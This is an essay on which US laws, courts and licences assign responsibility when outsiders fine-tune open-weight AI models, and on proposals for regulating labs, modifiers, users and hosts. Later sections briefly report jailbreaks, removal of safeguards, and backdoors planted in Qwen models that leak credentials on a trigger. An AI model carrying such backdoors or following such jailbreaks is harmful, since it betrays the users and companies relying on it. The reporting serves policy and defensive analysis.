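The United States has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI models that puts its duties on whoever trains them. None of the three laws has a clear rule, like Europe's one-third threshold, for when an outsider who changes a model becomes responsible for it, though a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 did.

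### California's first attempt

The bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned one of these models would become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 processor running at half its peak speed, that much computing costs about $34 million, so a company that met the compute threshold would usually have met the spending threshold too. Anyone who did not meet both thresholds had no duties as a developer, and the original lab kept its own.

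Critics objected, with some justification, that labs would have to answer for what others did to their models. Before releasing a covered model, a lab had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The lab also had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including ones that gave the model new tools or removed its safeguards.

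But the bill required labs to take reasonable care, not to guarantee the result. It covered only harms that the lab's own work or release had caused or materially enabled, and a lab had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. These limits answer most of the objection for closed models but less of it for open weights, because a lab can't add safeguards to copies people already have. If a lab found an unreasonable risk that outsiders would use its model to cause a critical harm, its only lawful choice might have been not to publish the weights. In 2024 this was mostly a worry about future models, since Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with only 38% of the compute needed for the bill to cover it.

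The definition of a derivative also had a gap that lawmakers are unlikely to have intended. Read literally, it included a fine-tune below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. So an unmodified copy of a model counted as a derivative, but a copy fine-tuned for $3,000 did not, unless it fell under another part of the definition.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's training compute. It also required the lab to give outsiders enough information to work out whether they had crossed it, as the blogger thezvi explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Europe could benefit from a similar disclosure rule, because modifiers there can face a much lower threshold when a lab keeps its figures secret. The later text's fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was simpler, but it would have become stricter as models grew. For a model trained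 with 10²⁷ FLOP, it is only 3% of the original compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds, objecting in his veto message that it picked out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group, which guided the drafting of California's next bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

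### Who counts as the developer now

That next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions:

| Law | Status | Models covered | Heavier duties apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
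| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

The laws call a model above the compute threshold a frontier model, and whoever trains it a frontier developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a lab trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model, even if it calls the second stage a separate project.

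The law is less clear when different companies do the two stages. Suppose a lab trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an outside company adds 4 × 10²⁵. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats the threshold as cumulative, so the finished model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has used that much.

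A regulator could count the lab's compute as the outside company's, since the law counts the original training run towards the model. Counting only the company's own compute fits the definition of a developer better, but leaves a frontier model with no frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same problem because it uses the same wording.

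Illinois came close to settling who counts as the developer of a modified model. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a replacement text for the state's bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) said that a lab would not count as the developer of a version made by somebody unaffiliated with it, and that the person who made the version would count only if they met the definition themselves. The engrossed bill that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not include these provisions. Its definition is also looser than California's, because it covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without specifying whose computing power. A cautious company might worry more about that wording than about California's.

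Companies that only use, host or license other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hugging Face therefore takes on no duties under the act by hosting a lab's weights, nor does someone who sells a harness by running a lab's model in it.

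All of these definitions treat open and closed models the same. Each law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so a lab that publishes a frontier model's weights must publish a transparency report. Large labs must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but this requirement does not apply to weights they have already published.

New York's original bill would also have covered some distilled models that cost at least $5 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. The version that takes effect in January counts only compute, so it will normally not cover a small model trained on a frontier model's answers.

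### Why most outsiders are exempt

The compute threshold in the three state laws, 10²⁶ FLOP, excludes nearly every outside developer, whatever their revenue. Only a handful of models exceed it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, almost certainly falls below the threshold. To exceed it, Moonshot would have to have trained Kimi K2.5 on about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The state laws therefore don't cover Composer 2, although the EU quite likely presumes that it poses systemic risk.

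The revenue threshold reduces the duties of a smaller company that does train a frontier model. It still has to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a company with revenue above $500 million has to publish a full safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. The revenue of affiliates counts, so a lab can't avoid these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. New York's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply only to companies above the threshold.

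The $500 million threshold makes sense for paperwork, since a start-up can't easily afford an audit department, but it is a poor guide to danger. A small company that removed the safeguards from a very capable model could do far more harm than a large one that trained it to write invoices.

### A small firm fine-tunes a very large model

Suppose an American lab with $10 billion in revenue publishes a model that it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model uses 500 billion weights for each token. A firm with ten employees fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text and sells the result to clinics as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Using the formula from the Commission's guidelines, the firm's compute is:

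6 × 500 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

The computation for this costs about $3,400. It is one ten-thousandth of the amount SB 1047 would have required to make the firm a developer, and about 1/33,000 of the threshold in the three state laws. It is also far below the European threshold, which for this model would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The lab is a large frontier developer under all three state laws, while the firm almost certainly isn't a frontier developer at all. Even if a regulator counted the lab's compute as the firm's, the firm's revenue would be too low for the heavier duties to apply.

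So these laws don't require anyone to test the chatbot. The lab must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but the chatbot is the firm's version.

The lab might still have to report an accident involving a model that an outsider has modified. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents that involve "their" frontier models, and it's uncertain whether a modified model is still the lab's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act, she wrote that a lab reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated party could describe the limits of what it knew. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), implies that she expected labs to make such reports at least sometimes. The reporting section of the amended act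 doesn't mention modified models.

These laws do not address most mistakes a medical chatbot could make, because they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a chatbot's error would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

### Federal policy on open models

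An executive order created a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring. A voluntary scheme can give the government an early look at a dangerous model, but a lab that refuses to take part breaks no law by publishing.

Policymakers in Washington have argued more about where open models come from than about who modifies them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House and Congress discussed proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Most of Silicon Valley opposed the proposals, and in August Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling for a strong American ecosystem of open models. GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports that Senator Jim Banks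 asked the administration the same month for incentives to develop American open-weight models and tighter limits on Chinese firms' access to American chips.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act aims to promote American models. It was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department find out what stops people from using American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse and possible help with weapons.

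The bill gives modifiers no safety duties, but its support would depend on who made a model. It would support only models that Americans develop and make available, and would exclude models from adversary countries or companies those countries control. Composer 2 would be a hard case because Cursor, an American company, built it from a Chinese model. Evans's summary doesn't make clear whether the model would qualify if Cursor published its weights.

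President Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. One of his executive orders directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in his later policy framework he calls for overriding state laws, including those on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine consider the California and New York laws prime targets. Illinois still passed its own law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

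An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a bipartisan House bill from March 2026 that would create federal transparency rules. If Congress does override the states, the wording will matter a great deal to anyone who modifies models, because overriding only the AI safety laws would leave injured people free to sue for negligence, while a broader override might block those suits.

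### Negligence

If the firm's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose and she ends up in hospital, she can sue under tort law, the mostly state-made rules on compensation for injuries. She can't sue for a breach of New York's or Illinois's AI law, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. New York's act does preserve existing rights to sue. California's law doesn't expressly bar private lawsuits, though it leaves civil penalties to the attorney general.

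Under settled negligence law, she has to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Her case against the firm would be fairly ordinary, because the firm chose the medical text, sold the chatbot for this purpose and could have tested it on questions about doses. The clinic might be liable too if it let patients rely on the answers without a pharmacist checking them.

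The lab would be harder to sue, because she would have to show that the lab should have foreseen this kind of mistake and could reasonably have done something about it. As in a European case, comparing the original model's answers with the chatbot's would help show whether the fine-tuning caused the mistake.

Liability is harder to assign when someone misuses a model deliberately. If a criminal removes a published model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the lab will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless precisely because it created the risk of such a crime. It is unclear how they would apply this to published weights.

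In such a case, the victim could cite OpenAI's study of how dangerous a malicious developer could make gpt-oss as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger, while OpenAI could use the same study to show that it took care. A lab that did no such study could still be found negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California case, the law would cover the lab, the medical firm and the clinic.

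AB 316 creates no new claim and does not make all three liable. Each defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury or that another defendant was more to blame. But neither the lab nor the firm can defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

### Product liability

Strict product liability, like the EU's directive, doesn't require proof of carelessness. American courts have applied it to physical goods for decades, but it's much less settled whether it covers software, and even less settled whether it covers model weights that a lab gives away. In a 1991 case about two people who fell ill after relying on a mushroom guide, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book weren't a product, though it suggested that software might be.

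In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its answers. This early ruling about a finished app makes a claim against the firm that sells the medical chatbot more plausible, but it has less bearing on the lab that published the weights.

If courts do treat weights as a product, they could use old cases about altered machines to help divide the blame. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for defective design, because the employer had substantially modified a machine that was safe when it left the factory.

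The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose safety guard someone had removed. It held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a modification it could foresee. By analogy, a lab might not be liable when a fine-tuner strips out a model's safeguards, but it might have to warn that even innocent fine-tuning can weaken them. A warning on the model's download page would cost almost nothing. This is only an analogy, though, and other states have different rules on altered products.

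The lab also resembles a company that makes parts for other people's products. The maker of a part is generally liable if the part itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in fitting it into the finished product and that made the product defective. Publishing weights for strangers probably isn't a substantial role. The lab would more likely be liable if it had sent engineers to help the firm build its medical chatbot.

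### What licences allow and require

A licence tells people what they may do with a model, whether they must credit its developer and which uses the developer forbids. It usually also disclaims liability. These four licences differ most in their conditions for large companies:

| Licence | Permission | Credit | Forbidden uses | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone may use, change and redistribute the work, including its contributors' relevant patents | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files | None | No warranty; excludes most damages |
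| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Broad, but companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission | Display "Built with Llama", and start the names of derivative models with "Llama" | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | No warranty; users must cover claims against Meta that arise from their use |
| Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 | Anyone may use, change, redistribute and sell it | Keep the notice; products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2.5" | None | No warranty or liability |
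| Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1 | Covers weights, code, data and documents under several kinds of intellectual property | Pass on the licence and notices | None, and no conditions on the model's outputs | No warranty or liability |

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW for models, so that a single licence would cover everything in a release. Moonshot's licence is the MIT licence with one added condition that does not affect small developers.

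If Cursor had relied on Moonshot's public licence for Composer 2 and its product exceeded either limit, it would have had to display the name. Its commercial partnership with Moonshot may have replaced those terms.

Meta's licence formally gives it the most control. Meta can forbid particular uses and end the licence of a developer who breaks the terms. But it has to find that developer first, and an acceptable use policy won't deter someone planning a cyberattack.

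### Disclaimers and injured strangers

All four licences say that the developer offers the model without any warranty. Such a term can be quite effective between the lab and the medical firm. If the chatbot fails and the firm loses its customers, the firm will struggle to recover the lost profits from the lab.

The injured patient, unlike the firm, never agreed to the licence. A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, so the lab can't use a term the firm accepted as a defence to her claim. She would still have to prove the lab's negligence or a defect, which may be difficult for the reasons above.

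Under Meta's licence, the firm has also promised to cover third-party claims that arise from its use of the model. If the patient won $2 million from Meta, Meta could ask the firm to reimburse it, but a firm with ten employees might not have the money. The patient could keep her compensation whether or not the firm paid.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Licences for ordinary open-source software are backed by copyright. Copying a program without permission is normally infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a licensor could sue someone who ignored such conditions for copyright infringement, not just for breach of contract.

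Copyright may not protect model weights. American law protects original work by a human author, and no human chooses the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1. A training program adjusts them to fit the data. Hard work and expense don't earn copyright either, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the effort of compiling a telephone directory didn't make its listings copyrightable.

A lab could reply that the weights express its researchers' choices of data, architecture and training settings. It could also compare weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine produces the final file. That comparison is weak, because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. Whether copyright covers weights remains an open question, but it is much more likely to cover the code and documentation published with a model.

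If copyright doesn't protect model weights, a lab can still enforce its licence as a contract against people who accepted it, for example by clicking a button before downloading. It would have a much weaker claim against someone who got the weights from a copy on another site and agreed to nothing. Trade secret law wouldn't help, because the lab published the weights itself.

Some developers replace Google's Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 on their own fine-tunes. If Google has copyright in Gemma's weights, its licence conditions still apply to anyone who downloads such a fine-tune. If it doesn't, Google may have a contract claim against the developer who changed the licence, but probably none against people who relied on the new licence.

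## Proposals for where responsibility should attach

If a ten-person firm fine-tunes a very large open model on medical text and sells it to clinics, neither the American state AI laws nor Europe's rules for general-purpose models require anyone to test the result. Different proposals would close this gap by putting duties on the lab that published the weights, the developer who modified the model, the site that hosted it or the business that used it. Some people think existing law is enough.

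### The argument for regulating the publisher

The argument for putting duties on labs goes like this:

1. Outside developers depend on base models that few organisations can train.
2. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
3. The last chance to prevent harm from all the later versions therefore comes before publication, while the lab still has the only copies.
4. So the law should make the lab look for dangers, and deal with them, before it publishes.

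It is hard to dispute that publication is permanent. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's letter against restricting open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The claim about dependence has held up better than some people expected. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, estimated that training a powerful model cost about $100 million, which even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 list could afford. He also thought volunteers could pool the processors in their gaming computers. More than three years later, the strongest published weights still come from a few companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further, saying that people with open weights can use a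 frontier model but not improve on it. That is too strong, because Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 at programming, though it still needed Moonshot's model to start from.

The argument also assumes that a lab can learn enough before release to do something useful. Sometimes it can, as when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before deciding to publish it, but other cases are harder.

### Distillation, foreign labs and surprises

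Distillation makes it cheaper to produce a base model, so more organisations may be able to publish one. It also lets a closed model contribute to an open one without the closed model's developer consenting. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Anthropic helped to create an open-weight model that it never chose to publish, and holding it to a publisher's duties for that model would make little sense. Moonshot decided to release Kimi K3 and could have tested it first, so the argument for holding the publisher responsible still identifies the right company, as long as the law can reach it.

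American law often can't reach the lab that published a model, because many widely used models are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models 36.5%, according to the site's own figures, which the Manhattan Institute cites. Longpre and colleagues found a much lower share for China, but they couldn't assign most recent downloads to any country. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on the site. A rule that made American labs publish less could push developers towards Chinese models without making anyone safer.

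SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that the Trump administration has debated stopping American companies from using Chinese models. Anthropic objects that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. It thinks pre-release testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some cooperation on biological weapons because it also has reason to fear them.

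A government can at least test foreign models after their release. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Such tests can't prevent publication, but the results show that labs' choices can make a large difference. Determined attackers can bypass the safeguards on open weights, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that this makes them "effectively meaningless." But safeguards can still matter for users such as a clinic's patients, most of whom won't try to bypass them.

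Outside developers can add things to a model that no publisher would expect. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model disclosed a software project's credentials when its input contained a secret trigger. Alibaba could have guessed that somebody might do this, but testing the original model could not have revealed the backdoor, because it was added later. By contrast, any lab can foresee that people will remove its model's refusals, because hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA do it for fun.

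The argument is therefore strongest for severe dangers that come from what a model can already do, or could do after a predictable change. It gives little reason to hold a lab responsible for a flaw someone else introduced.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3's performance also set off a public argument about restricting open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, responded to the model's release by signing a letter to Washington. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

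The version of the letter that Microsoft published on 24 July argues that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find faults in open models and develop safeguards for them. It asks the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It says protections should respond to real and demonstrated harms. The letter admits that modified models are hard to trace, but it neither proposes tracing them nor says who should answer for them.

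Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied ever calling for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted governments to act against industrial-scale distillation and keep powerful chips out of China.

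Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years at best. The letter's claim looks stronger for cybersecurity, where Hugging Face turned to an open model after closed ones refused to help it investigate a break-in.

Amodei didn't explain what should happen when an open model fails the test. This made the statement ambiguous to Alexander, who says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a failed test means the lab can't publish, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing that model, though not on open weights in general. The law firm Mishcon de Reya replied to Anthropic that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone. That rules out some popular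 ideas, such as a duty to monitor everyone who uses a model, which nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. Signing the letter also required very little of companies. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI signed it but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia formed three days later to share security tools. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools that it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

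### How much proof to require before release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that labs publish advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can deal with the risks. They argue that open weights have "no undo button", so waiting for evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They also worry that well-meaning developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

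In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict publication. He used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which maintains the open image model Stable Diffusion. He would allow labs to publish unless their models posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. He objects to making labs liable for what other people do with their models. A closed lab can watch and suspend its customers while an open one can't, so the same liability rule would fall harder on open labs. But he would accept a requirement that labs get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and write down why they decided to publish.

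The two proposals disagree less about testing than about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators find that a fine-tuned version of a new model answers virology questions better than any existing open model, but can't tell whether it would help a beginner in a real laboratory. Özcan and colleagues would probably keep the weights private, while Brooks would probably publish them. Such results may be common, judging by OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

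Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software project Drupal, proposes a stricter test for governments. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his site dri.es, he says a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be. The second condition is hard for a single country to meet while labs elsewhere keep publishing similar models. Like OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, his test could miss risk that builds up over many releases.

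American labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that any lab using it publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three ways of addressing risks from modified models. They write about the EU and the UK and assume that governments will regulate the labs that train base models, so their article isn't an independent argument for that regulation. They count both people who fine-tune models and people who build harnesses as downstream developers.

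| Option | Possible duties | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Register, test the modified model, report incidents | The regulator can act directly against whoever created the danger | There are thousands of modifiers, many of them small, and some can't see or fix what they have broken |
| Regulate labs | Consider likely modifications when assessing risk; restrict or monitor them | It covers few companies and builds on what many already do | Labs can't foresee everything, and many of the duties don't work for open weights |
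| Add no regulation | None; governments clarify liability law or publish voluntary guidance | It needs little legislation, and courts can deal with dangers that nobody predicted | Developers may ignore guidance, and victims may be unable to prove carelessness |

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine these proposals in stages. They would start with voluntary guidance, advising modifiers to choose well-documented base models, update the documentation and assess the modified model if they suspect they have made it more dangerous. They would advise labs to say which modifications they prohibit, recommend tests for modified models and number their versions clearly.

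Any law that requires labs to assess their models should also require them to consider how others might modify those models. A lab would have to work out which changes could raise the risk to an unacceptable level and add safeguards where feasible. Several of the measures that Williams and colleagues discuss, such as checking customers' identities and limiting how much they can fine-tune, only work through an API. For open weights, labs can mainly use testing, a margin of safety in their risk assessments, clear instructions, and the choice not to publish.

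Governments would also monitor the harm that modified models cause, and would regulate modifiers only if voluntary guidance and duties on labs proved insufficient. When Williams and colleagues looked for such harm in 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable examples. They suggest this may be because it's hard to show that a modification caused the harm.

### Duties on people who modify models

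Modifiers choose the new training data and can test the result, so they are often the first people who could notice a problem. Regulating them would also prevent a lab from evading a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

The main difficulty with holding modifiers responsible is how many of them there are. Microsoft's service for adapting and using OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, and Hugging Face hosts far more fine-tuned models than that. A regulator couldn't check them all. Small companies might give up or quietly ignore the law. If the law applied only to modifiers, labs might also spend less on safety, as in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's game.

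Williams and colleagues answer with a narrow test. A modifier would have duties only if the law already covered the base model and one of these was true:

- The modifier had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. This could be a warning from the lab, a large improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of computing power.

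People who met the test would have to register, explain what they had changed and what they planned to do with the model, and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

This would cover someone who strips out a model's safeguards for a few dollars, which Europe's one-third threshold doesn't. It might also cover hobbyists who remove refusals to get a model to write horror stories, and few of them seem likely to register. A more serious weakness is that developers who run no tests have less reason to believe anything is wrong, so a careful firm could take on duties that a careless one avoids. A prominent warning from the lab would help by giving everyone who read it a reason to check. Requiring one inexpensive safety test from anyone who sells a modified version of a regulated model might help more.

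### Comparisons with drugs and aircraft

Other industries already have rules for changing somebody else's product. Williams and colleagues begin with generic drugs. Before selling a generic, a manufacturer must show regulators that it is equivalent to the brand-name drug. In the United States, for example, the generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Controls also apply to the original manufacturer, which in the EU and the UK can notify the regulator of a minor change to an approved drug but needs approval for a major one. By analogy, a developer might have to show that a fine-tuned model does as well on safety tests as the original model.

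The analogy is a bit strained, since a fine-tuned model, unlike a generic drug, is meant to do something different from the original. Buytaert also points out that regulators approve drugs for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to list.

Aircraft regulation is a better match. A company that wants to fit new winglets (the upturned tips on some wings) needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test how the winglets affect the aircraft's performance and safety, because a well-made part can still make an aircraft unsafe. Regulators distinguish these changes from minor ones that hardly affect weight, balance, strength or handling. They may require a completely new certificate for a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software.

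A rule for AI like aviation's would make developers who modify a model test the finished model, not just inspect their new training data. But aircraft engineers usually know which changes are minor, while fine-tuners don't, because data that looks harmless can weaken a model's refusals. Aviation regulators have also already certified the original aircraft, whereas nobody certifies base models.

Rules for food and chemicals suggest some more modest ideas. A lab can tell developers how to use its model safely, as makers of food additives must do for food companies. Developers who modify a model could record which model they started from and what they changed, so that investigators could trace a fault back after an accident. European food businesses already have to keep similar records of who supplied each product and whom they supplied. European suppliers of ammonium nitrate, which bomb-makers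 can use, also have to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, but a lab can't do this for a public download.

### Duties on businesses that use models

Howard would regulate the use of models instead of their development. He argues that a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to something, so training one can't be harmful in itself. Medicine is his example of a high-risk use. He would make the people most responsible for an application directly liable for harm, and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

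The business that builds or runs a product controls what data the model can read, which tools it can use and when a person has to approve an action. A model might write a command that deletes a database, but the command won't run unless somebody has given the product permission to run it.

Suppliers of open models are already telling their customers to take on this work. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open weights on their own machines. They warn that these companies may have to supply safety controls that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security. They recommend filtering inputs and outputs, restricting access, keeping people involved and watching for newly discovered weaknesses. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic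 AI Foundation likewise said that businesses have to secure the systems they deploy. This is good practical advice, though it also suits companies that would rather their customers carried the burden.

A business can't guard against every fault in a model somebody else trained. The ProjectDiscovery researchers thought almost nothing companies run today would detect their backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a business confirm that it has received exactly the file the developer published. Signatures would reveal later tampering, but not a fault already in the published file.

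Rules for businesses also do nothing about criminals who run a model themselves. Howard would instead protect their likely targets, for example by securing laboratories and machines that print DNA. He admits this could be a big job but says it is less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. This is a fair argument against the global surveillance he was criticising, but a weaker one against requiring a few labs to test their models before publishing them.

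### Duties on hosting sites

A regulator might want to put the duties on Hugging Face because many modified models pass through it. Hugging Face can show where a model came from, scan its files, restrict downloads and remove its page. It may also be the only organisation that could warn the users of thousands of derivatives at once.

Hugging Face can't tell what each of its nearly two million models will do. Some model files can run harmful code when a user opens them. The site can scan for this, but researchers at the security company F5 Labs say such scans don't guarantee safety. Faults in the weights are much harder to find. In an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If Hugging Face were liable for every harmful model, it would probably remove anything that looked doubtful, including a lot of harmless work by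 hobbyists. The dangerous models could move to another site.

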